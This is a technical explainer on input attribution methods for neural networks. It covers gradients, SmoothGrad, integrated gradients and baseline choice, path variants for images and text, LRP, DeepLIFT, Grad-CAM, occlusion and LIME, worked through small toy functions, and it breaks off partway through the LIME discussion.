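# Input attribution methods for neural networks, and whether they explain the data or the model

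## What an attribution is and what it might explain

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of a neural network. Each method gives every part of the input, or *input feature*, a score for its share in the output. The features are pixels when an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", tokens (words or pieces of words) when a language model responds to a prompt, and columns of the applicant's record, such as income or age, when a bank's model assesses a loan. Engineers use the scores to debug models and to check whether the models rely on things they should ignore. It is less settled whether the scores carry information about the network or mostly about the input.

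### Networks, logits and gradients

A neural network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a second list of numbers called biases, and passes the results through an activation function. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

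The layers, applied in sequence, compute one function from inputs to outputs. Bollig uses one symbol for the network and another for the function it computes, and this distinction is important for attribution. The *function* is which output goes with which input, while the *implementation* is the weights and internal steps that produce the output.

Someone can have all of a network's weights and still not understand what it computes. Bollig compares two small networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra shows that the network returns the larger input. The second has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and Bollig finds it less clear what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. These outputs are close to the larger input, so the second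 network may approximate the first, but nobody would see that from the weights at a glance. Networks in practical use can have millions of weights.

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Attribution methods often explain the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because a drop in other classes' scores can be enough to raise a class's probability. If the logits are 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.88. Lowering the cat logit to 0 raises that probability to 0.95, even though the evidence for a dog has not changed.

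The same paper introduced the simplest attribution for deep image classifiers. The method starts from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image. The weights of that approximation are the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when each input feature changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result as an image, which they called a saliency map. The more general term for scores drawn over an image is "attribution map".

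A large gradient at a pixel means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. This describes the network's behavior only on images very close to the input, so *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) overstates what the gradient shows when it describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at".

### Baselines and shares

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, not how much of the output is due to that feature. Dividing an output among input features requires something to compare the output with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they already have in mind what would have happened without the cause. They build this comparison into their formal definition of an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per input feature. Each number gives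 that feature's contribution to the output at a given input, relative to a second input called the *baseline*, which represents the absence of the input features. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Many methods also aim for *completeness*, meaning that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

The choice of baseline can change how an attribution divides credit among features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients on the way from baseline to input) gives each feature half the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, because only that feature differs from the baseline. Neither attribution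 is wrong, since each divides up the change in output from a different baseline, but a reader can't interpret either one without knowing which baseline it used.

Training-data attribution scores the examples a network learned from rather than the parts of its current input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies both kinds of attribution to one passage of generated text, shading the prompt's tokens by their scores in one panel and listing similar passages from the training data in another.

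### One function, two networks

The function min(x1, x2) returns the smaller of two numbers and is simple enough to work through by hand. Sundararajan and colleagues used it, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), to compare two attribution methods. It can be built from ReLUs in more than one way. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) builds it as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), called network A here. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) builds it as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), called network B here, and mentions that there are several possibilities.

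A and B give the same output for every input. If x1 is the smaller number, the ReLU in A returns zero and A outputs x1, while B starts from x2 and subtracts its excess over x1. If x2 is smaller, the roles swap. The two compare as follows at (1, 3).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) | x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) |
| Hidden unit | ReLU(−2) = 0 | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| Output | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
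| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output with the hidden unit forced to 0 | 1 | 3 |

(A strictly layered network needs two more units to carry the plain term past the hidden layer: ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) is just x1. "The hidden unit" here means the one that compares the two inputs.)

The two networks have the same gradient for different reasons. In A, the hidden unit is off, so only the direct term responds, and the output rises with x1 but does not change with x2. In B, x2 acts directly at a rate of +1 and through the hidden unit at a rate of −1, so its effects cancel. x1 acts only through the hidden unit, where two minus signs multiply to give a positive rate. The pair (1, 0) alone is not enough to tell which network it came from, but switching off the hidden unit would distinguish them.

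### Three ways to be "about the data"

People who say that an attribution is about the data and not the model may be referring to its form, its object or its cause. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

By definition, an attribution assigns scores only to the input. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), it gives one score for x1 and one for x2, but none for any hidden unit. It can therefore show where in the input an influence came from, but not how the network turned that influence into an output. According to Bau Lab's course page *Week 7*, attribution gives what the model used, "not how it was processed internally".

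The point is also weaker than it sounds, because scores that lie on the data can still carry information about the model. Given the same input (1, 3), Bollig's tidy network for the larger of two numbers returns 3 and has the gradient (0, 1), whereas A and B have the gradient (1, 0). Since the input is the same, the difference in scores comes from the network.

The complaint about the object of an attribution is that it describes the function and not the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this, and proposed a requirement called *implementation invariance*, under which two networks that compute the same function must always get the same attribution. They argued that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which doesn't involve how the network is built. Training might end at A or at B depending on the random initial weights, and they thought it undesirable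 for the scores to depend on that. Not every method meets the requirement. Whether a given method does, and what anyone could then infer about the inside of the network, has to be proved from the method's definition.

Whether invariance is a defect depends on what "the model" means. LIME is a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. *Position* (2026), which recasts explainable AI as a problem of causality, classes LIME as a technique that explains the function from input to output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) places it among methods that explain by sensitivity and feature importance rather than by internal mechanism. These descriptions are compatible, because the function and the mechanism are both facts about the model, and LIME bears on the function. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare feature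 attribution to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response and left out mental processes. They also borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish what a system computes, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical or software medium that runs them. For A and B, "implementation" covers the algorithm as well as the medium.

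Two networks that give the same output on every input, like A and B, can still respond differently to intervention, as in the last row of the table. This matters to anyone who wants to edit a network or monitor its hidden units, but it can't make B give a wrong answer that A would have avoided. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one relying on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts. The example of A and B suggests some care in applying this warning, because the brittle shortcut is a danger when two networks agree on the test set but differ on other inputs. Such networks compute different functions, which an attribution might in principle tell apart.

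The complaint about cause would be the most damaging if it were true. An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a dog in a photograph without a trained network. If an attribution map looks much like that outline, the network may have relied on the outline, or the method may have copied the structure of the image into the map. Examining the map more closely won't show which. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that the scores on a watermark depended far more on whether it was present in the test image than on what the network had learned about it. The distribution of the data can have a similar effect when input features that tend to occur together share credit more because they are correlated than because of how the network uses them.

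The definition of an attribution doesn't settle this, and the answer may differ from method to method. To find out, an experimenter has to hold the image fixed, change what the network has learned, and see whether the map changes. A map can depend on what the network has learned and still describe only part of it. For example, the function fully determines the gradient at (1, 3), but that gradient is the same for A and B.

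### Where attribution sits in interpretability

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divide the study of neural networks into four approaches:

- Behavioural work treats the network as a black box and relates inputs to outputs.
- Attributional work traces an output back to the contributions of input features, using gradients.
- Concept-based work searches the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass along, for high-level concepts, often by training a small classifier to detect them.
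- Mechanistic interpretability builds up from neurons, layers and connections to the computation itself. It explains a network by its *internal features*, patterns or directions in the activations that stand for something, and by the computations that link them.

The categories overlap. Bereska and Gavves cite LIME and Shapley values under the behavioural heading, presumably because such methods only need to run the network on altered inputs. Shapley values are a way of sharing credit borrowed from game theory. But like the gradient, these methods produce a score for each input feature, and Sarpong and Commey group them with the gradient methods, as do Barez and colleagues.

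The survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers methods up to mid-2026, calls an analysis mechanistic only if it examines the network's internals and supports causal claims by intervening, for example by switching a component off. Input attribution does not qualify, because it identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that link them to outputs. *Mechanistic?* (2024) similarly reserves the narrow sense of "mechanistic" for research that finds causal mechanisms in intermediate representations.

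The plain gradient contains no information specific to the network's layers, even though the backward pass runs through every one of them. Changing each input feature slightly in turn and rerunning the network would give nearly the same numbers.

Barez and colleagues still recommend attribution for triage, debugging and a first round of auditing, but consider it insufficient alone when someone needs an explanation of the internal computation. They add that the same methods can score internal representations instead of pixels or tokens, and that attribution then begins to overlap with mechanistic interpretability. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) go further in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal components all draw on perturbations, gradients and linear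 approximations, and differ mainly in what they score.

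## Methods built on the gradient

The plain gradient needs one backward pass and no baseline, so it takes about as little compute as an attribution can. But its maps are noisy, it measures the output's rate of change rather than the amount a feature contributes, and it can be zero for a feature that matters a lot. Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are meant to fix these faults without modifying the network.

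### The plain gradient

For an output f and an input x, the plain gradient gives input feature i the score

|∂f/∂xᵢ|

Some versions keep the gradient's sign, but in photographs the sign is hard to interpret. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball. Brightening its pixels may raise the class score if the ball is white on a dark background and lower it if the ball is dark on a bright one, though the pixels matter in both cases. They got clearer attribution maps by using absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

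Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object. They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network that had learned from class labels alone and had never seen a box drawn around an object. A colour segmentation program started from the gradient map, treating pixels above the map's 95th percentile as object and pixels below the 30th as background. Even with five guesses per image, the resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which had more supervision. That is respectable for a network trained without object locations, so the gradient does carry information about location. The result is weaker evidence about importance, partly because the segmentation program also helped determine the boxes.

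### Gradient times input

In a linear model, the amount a feature adds to the output is its weight times its value. Gradient times input carries this over to a network by putting the gradient in place of the weight:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. Zero is therefore an implicit baseline. Computing the product takes one more multiplication per feature than computing the gradient alone.

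The function F = x1 · x2 shows how the estimate can go wrong. At (2, 3), the output is 6 and the gradient is (x2, x1) = (3, 2), so gradient times input is (6, 6). These scores add up to 12, twice the output. Each score is correct on its own, since setting either input to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0. But the method counts the same 6 twice, because the output is nonzero only when both inputs are.

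Gradient times input can satisfy completeness for some nonlinear functions, so Sarpong and Commey are slightly too strict when they write that it does so only for linear ones. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), the method gives (1, 0), which adds up to the output of 1.

Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a feature with the value 0 a score of 0. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They also warn that some of the sharpness of these maps may come from edges in the photograph itself.

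Multiplying by the input does not help where the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In a sequence that the network classified correctly, gradient times input missed GATA, although the label depends on it. This happens because a ReLU has a gradient of zero when it is off, even if its being off affects the output. In a toy network from the same paper, moving both inputs from 0 to −1 switches off a ReLU and lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet both gradients are 0 at (−1, −1).

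### SmoothGrad

Maps of the plain gradient tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of this speckle came from meaningless small-scale variation in the gradient, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. To look for such variation, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with too little added noise for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

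A gradient that changes this fast is more informative as a local average than at one point. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time, and averages:

(1/n) × Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is an independent sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance with σ at 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. With 50 samples, the method takes 50 backward passes instead of one.

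The evidence for SmoothGrad in that paper is visual. In a random sample of 200 images, the highlights in its maps stayed on the object more consistently than those in maps from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. There was no ground truth, so the comparison can't establish that the smoother map describes the network better.

Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients over noisy copies of x, as SmoothGrad does, gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the mean of f over those copies. SmoothGrad thus explains a slightly different function from the one in use. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. The noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values, where the network has never operated. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds noise from such samples in almost every SmoothGrad map,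 in proportions of up to 12.62%.

### Integrated gradients

SmoothGrad does little for a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has a single input x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Averaging the gradient over copies of the input with added noise of standard deviation 0.5 would raise it only to about 0.02, because few copies fall below 1, where the slope is not 0. Yet the output is 0 at the baseline x = 0, so the change in x from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output of 1.

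This flattening is called saturation, and it occurs in large networks too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, on a series of images from the baseline to a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the photograph is taken where the curve is flat.

Integrated gradients collects gradients from the whole series. It moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line, averages the gradient over all points on the line, and multiplies each feature's average by the amount that feature changed:

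IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path travelled, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any number of features. The derivation takes three steps. First, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the path, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). Second, feature i changes along the path at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

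g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Third, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the integrated gradients of the features, and therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient is undefined, but a path that crosses them at isolated points has the same integral.

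For F = x1 · x2 at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), the path is (2α, 3α). Along this path, the gradient for x1 is 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying that by the change in x1, which is 2, gives 3. The gradient for x2 is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying that by the change in x2, which is 3, also gives 3. The attributions are (3, 3), which add up to 6.

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

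IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Each point costs one gradient call. For F the sum behaves as follows.

| Steps (m) | Score of each feature | Total (the output is 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.30 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| 300 | 3.01 | 6.02 |

The single-step row is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise users to compare the two values and add steps if they disagree.

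This check catches arithmetic errors but not poor explanations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that infinitely many attributions fit, because one prediction is divided among many unknown scores. Giving every pixel an equal share would pass, for example. Enguehard's (2023) experiment on the language model BERT, in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, is consistent with this. Raising the number of steps from 50 to 250 cut the gap in the total from 0.304 to 0.055. Enguehard measured the quality of the scores by comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability when the top-scoring 20% of words are masked, and it rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

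Researchers have used integrated gradients to find faults in networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so the identical scores reflected the network rather than the molecule. In a question classifier, the scores showed that the word "charles" triggered predictions of a yes/no answer.

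### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, black pixels get no score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a photograph of a killer whale in which the map leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour leaves out pixels of that colour in the same way. The article also describes a medical model with blood sugar as an input feature. A reading of 0 would be fatal, but with an all-zero baseline it would get a score of 0.

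This follows from what a baseline is for, since a feature that counts as absent should get no credit. The trouble is that black, or zero, often has a meaning of its own. The article goes through several replacements for the black image, each with its own drawback:

- The valid image farthest from the input has no pixels in common with it, but contains a lot of information about it and so does not represent absence.
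- A blurred copy of the input looks like missing information to people, but favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring.
- Random noise favours no colour, but some noisy pixels will match the input by chance and lose their scores.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, averages over many baselines drawn from the training data, so a feature doesn't get zero attribution just because it happens to match one baseline. For each sample, the method picks a random training example x′ and a random point on the line from x′ to the input. It computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at that point, and averages the results over all samples. It needs more samples than integrated gradients to converge.

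The scores from expected gradients also depend partly on which reference data the user chooses. In a linear model, the method gives a feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the reference data. Suppose a linear loan model's output rises with income. The same applicant's income then gets a positive score if the reference population earns less on average than the applicant, and a negative score if it earns more, even though the model hasn't changed.

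The choice of baseline measurably affects the results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, a measure that combines how well adding the top-scoring pixels restores the class score and how far removing them lowers it. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. These scores don't show that blurring is best in general. In the 2020 article's removal tests, the blurred baseline did especially well when pixels were removed by blurring, and the article does not identify a best baseline overall.

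Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 treats the baseline as part of the question an attribution answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) sees an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes that question clear, but warns against using an average state that never occurs in the physical system. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which is applied to microscope slides of tissue, explains a "tumour" prediction relative to patches from tumour-free slides. It objects to the zero vector because zero may have an unintended meaning in the space where the network represents patches, and to the dataset average because it often favours the more common class.

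*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a counterfactual baseline for medical data, a version of the patient's data altered just enough to make the prediction neutral. The paper proves that if only the features that matter have changed, they receive the entire score. The proof relies on the multiplication by the difference between input and baseline, which also gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black. Unchanged features automatically score zero for the same reason, so the attribution can be no better than the procedure that chooses which features to change.

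*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead defines absence by the network's output. The method starts at the input and changes it step by step until the network assigns roughly equal probability to every class, adding up gradients along the way. On six ImageNet networks, it clearly improved one measure of quality but was only competitive on others.

However, a neutral output may not be enough to make an image a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce a score of zero for "elephant", and that attributions measured from that baseline could then reflect artefacts of the change. They wanted the baseline to contain no signal as well as to have a neutral score. Martino and Tschiatschek penalise fine-grained changes to the image, which should make such baselines less likely.

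Averaging over baselines can also change the total of the scores. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) spreads its baselines along the line from the original baseline to the input. For F at (2, 3), an even spread lowers each feature's score from 3 to 2. The scores then add up to 4, the output of 6 minus the average output along the path, which would mislead a reader who expects a total of 6.

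### The choice of path

The total attribution depends only on where the path starts and ends, but the split between features depends on the route. Suppose the path for F first raises x1 from 0 to 2 and then raises x2 from 0 to 3. F stays at 0 while x1 rises, because x2 is still 0, and then increases to 6 as x2 rises. The attribution is therefore (0, 6), and the opposite order gives (6, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always gives interchangeable features equal scores.

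A straight-line path has practical drawbacks. When the output saturates early, most of the path contributes weak or noisy gradients. The path also runs through half-faded images unlike anything in the training data. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network and brings in the least important pixels first, which left less noise outside the object in its examples. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) takes the shortest path under a measure other than straight-line distance. It also describes a method that emphasises the part of the path where the output changes fastest, and another that keeps the path near realistic images by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists more than a dozen extensions of integrated gradients, including one that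 gives larger gradients more weight.

Paths that rely on an image generator add computing time. They also make the attribution depend on two networks, the classifier and the generator, as Martino and Tschiatschek observe of one such method. A change in the map could come from either network.

An input can be unrealistic even when each of its features has a realistic value. In genetic data, every position in the genome has only a few possible values, but a path restricted to those values can still pass through combinations that nobody in the study has. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) therefore routes the path through observed cases.

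### Paths between words

The problem is more severe for text. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Integrated gradients scores each number, and a token's score is the sum of these scores. Only certain lists correspond to tokens, so most points on the line between two embeddings do not represent any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argued that gradients at such points are unreliable because the model has never learned to handle them.

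Their path stays closer to the vocabulary. To score "good" in "the movie was good!", the method looks among the nearest neighbours of "good" for an anchor word. It then adjusts the anchor's embedding so that every number lies between its value in "good" and its value in the baseline, and uses the result as the next point on the path. The search continues from the anchor. With points xᵏ running from baseline to input, the score is

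Σₖ ∂f(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

which keeps completeness, up to the error of the sum, because it still follows a path from baseline to input. For one model, the average distance to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sets of film reviews, and their method beat integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations.

The advantage depended on the baseline. Sanyal and Ren had used the padding token, which fills out short texts. Enguehard objected that its embedding is untrained and might lie near a meaningful word, and instead used the "mask" token, which marks the hidden words that BERT and similar models learn to fill in. With that baseline, the ordinary straight line had higher comprehensiveness than the word-by-word path in all nine combinations. This counts against the idea that points between words are the main problem, at least for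 these models. The question remains open, because Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, report gains on almost all their measures from another path that keeps close to real words.

Enguehard identified another problem with the straight-line path: it changes every word at once, so the blended sentence halfway along may mean something else. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word from "mask" to its actual value while the others stay fixed, then repeats this for each word. On BERT with one of the review sets, comprehensiveness rose from 0.345 to 0.392. The method multiplies the computation by the number of words, but with 10 steps per word it still did better than integrated gradients with 250 steps, which takes about the same computation for a 25-word sentence. It also does not satisfy completeness for the sentence as a whole. For F at (2, 3), moving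 one input at a time gives (6, 6), the same double counting as gradient times input.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the all-zero embedding as the baseline, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines. In each case, it leaves the tokens that mark the start and end of the text unchanged so that they score zero.

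A mask token is a good baseline only if the model has learned to treat it as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses one for a diffusion language model, which is trained throughout on partly masked text and learns to predict masked tokens at every position. Models that generate one token at a time have no such baseline, because zero and padding embeddings are unfamiliar inputs to them and don't signal missing information.

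Integrated gradients still has some use on those models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language models and vision-language models, finds it more reliable than the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents three methods that need no baseline. The simplest is the plain gradient, with each input token scored by the length of the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to the input token's embedding. In one example, it traced a small LLaMA model's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". The other two methods replace the logit with a measure of the whole distribution over next tokens or of the model's confidence. On tests that remove tokens, these beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and each needs only one backward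 pass.

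## Methods that redistribute the output, remove inputs or share credit

Gradient methods differentiate the network without modifying it. Other methods change the rules of the backward pass, remove parts of the input and rerun the network, or use a formula from game theory to divide the output among the inputs. These methods don't all give the same scores, even for a function as simple as min(x1, x2).

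### Changing the backward pass

An ordinary backward pass multiplies by the local slope at each step from the output back to the input. At a ReLU the slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so the signal either passes unchanged or stops. Guided backpropagation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, also requires the signal itself to be positive. Its maps tend to look cleaner than the gradient's, but they can't show which features lower the output.

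The extra condition can also send credit to the wrong feature. Networks A and B both compute min(x1, x2), and at (1, 3) both have the gradient (1, 0). In A, which is x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), the hidden unit is off and guided backpropagation also gives (1, 0). In B, which is x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), the hidden unit is on, but the network subtracts its output, so the backward signal reaching the unit is −1 and guided backpropagation blocks it. Only the direct term x2 remains, so the scores are (0, 1), even though a small change to x2 doesn't change B's output. In larger networks, guided backpropagation's maps may hardly change when an experimenter scrambles many of the weights.

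Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends back an amount instead of a slope. It starts with the value of the output, which it calls relevance, and each unit divides its relevance among its own inputs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation: the relevance in every layer should add up to the output. The basic rule for a layer of weights is the epsilon rule, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, write as

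Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢ × Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)

Here xᵢ is the value of input i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to unit j, and zⱼ is the weighted sum of unit j's inputs plus its bias. The small number ε prevents division by zero. An input that supplies three quarters of a unit's sum gets about three quarters of its relevance. Activation functions such as ReLU pass relevance back unchanged.

In network B at (1, 3), the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The direct term x2 receives a relevance of 3 and the hidden unit receives −2. That unit's sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so it passes −3 to x2 and +1 to x1. The totals are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, the same as gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey list the two methods as equivalent on ReLU networks without biases. On such networks, the epsilon rule therefore yields no information that gradient times input lacks, even though LRP visits every hidden unit. Other LRP rules depart from the gradient,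 such as the gamma rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use to reduce noise in image models.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, also works backward from the output but compares the input with a baseline. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit changes. In the backward pass, it replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with baseline 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, the full rise in the output. Integrated gradients gives the same score, but DeepLIFT needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

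The saving has a price. Sundararajan and colleagues call these ratios "discrete gradients" and point out that, unlike true gradients, they do not obey the chain rule in general. They give two networks that compute the same function:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both networks output 1. DeepLIFT gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Each pair of scores adds up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the discrepancy. DeepLIFT's scores differ because the second network subtracts 1 before its first ReLU and the first network subtracts it afterwards.

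Grad-CAM stops its backward pass before it reaches the pixels. It is meant for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of channels. Each channel Aₖ is a small grid of activations that keeps the rough layout of the photograph. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in a channel and averages these gradients to get one weight for the channel:

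ωₖ = average over positions of ∂f/∂Aₖ

The map is then

ReLU(Σₖ ωₖAₖ)

Suppose Grad-CAM gives two channels weights of 2 and −1. At a position where their activations are 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 5, so the map highlights that position. Where the activations are 1 and 3, the sum is −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The map therefore leaves out regions that count against the class. These scores belong to positions in an internal layer. Stretching the grid over the photograph treats them as pixel scores, which assumes that each position depends mainly on the part of the photograph beneath it.

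### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion needs no access to the network's weights. It sets one feature, or a patch of pixels, to the baseline, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), setting either number to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1) and add up to twice the output. The method can also miss features that can substitute for each other. For max(x1, x2) at (3, 3), setting either number to 0 leaves the output at 3, so the scores are (0, 0). Scoring every feature takes one forward pass per feature, plus one for the intact input.

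LIME removes or alters several features at once. It runs the network on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the results, usually giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. They depend heavily on which copies LIME uses and how much each one counts, as min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) shows:

- Switching each feature on or off gives four copies. The output is 1 for the intact copy and 0 for the other three, and a fit that weights all four equally gives (1/2, 1/2).
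- If the fit ignores the copy with both features off, it gives (1, 1), the same as occlusion.
- If the copies differ from (1, 3) only by small random amounts, so that x1 always stays smaller, the fit gives (1, 0), the same as the gradient.

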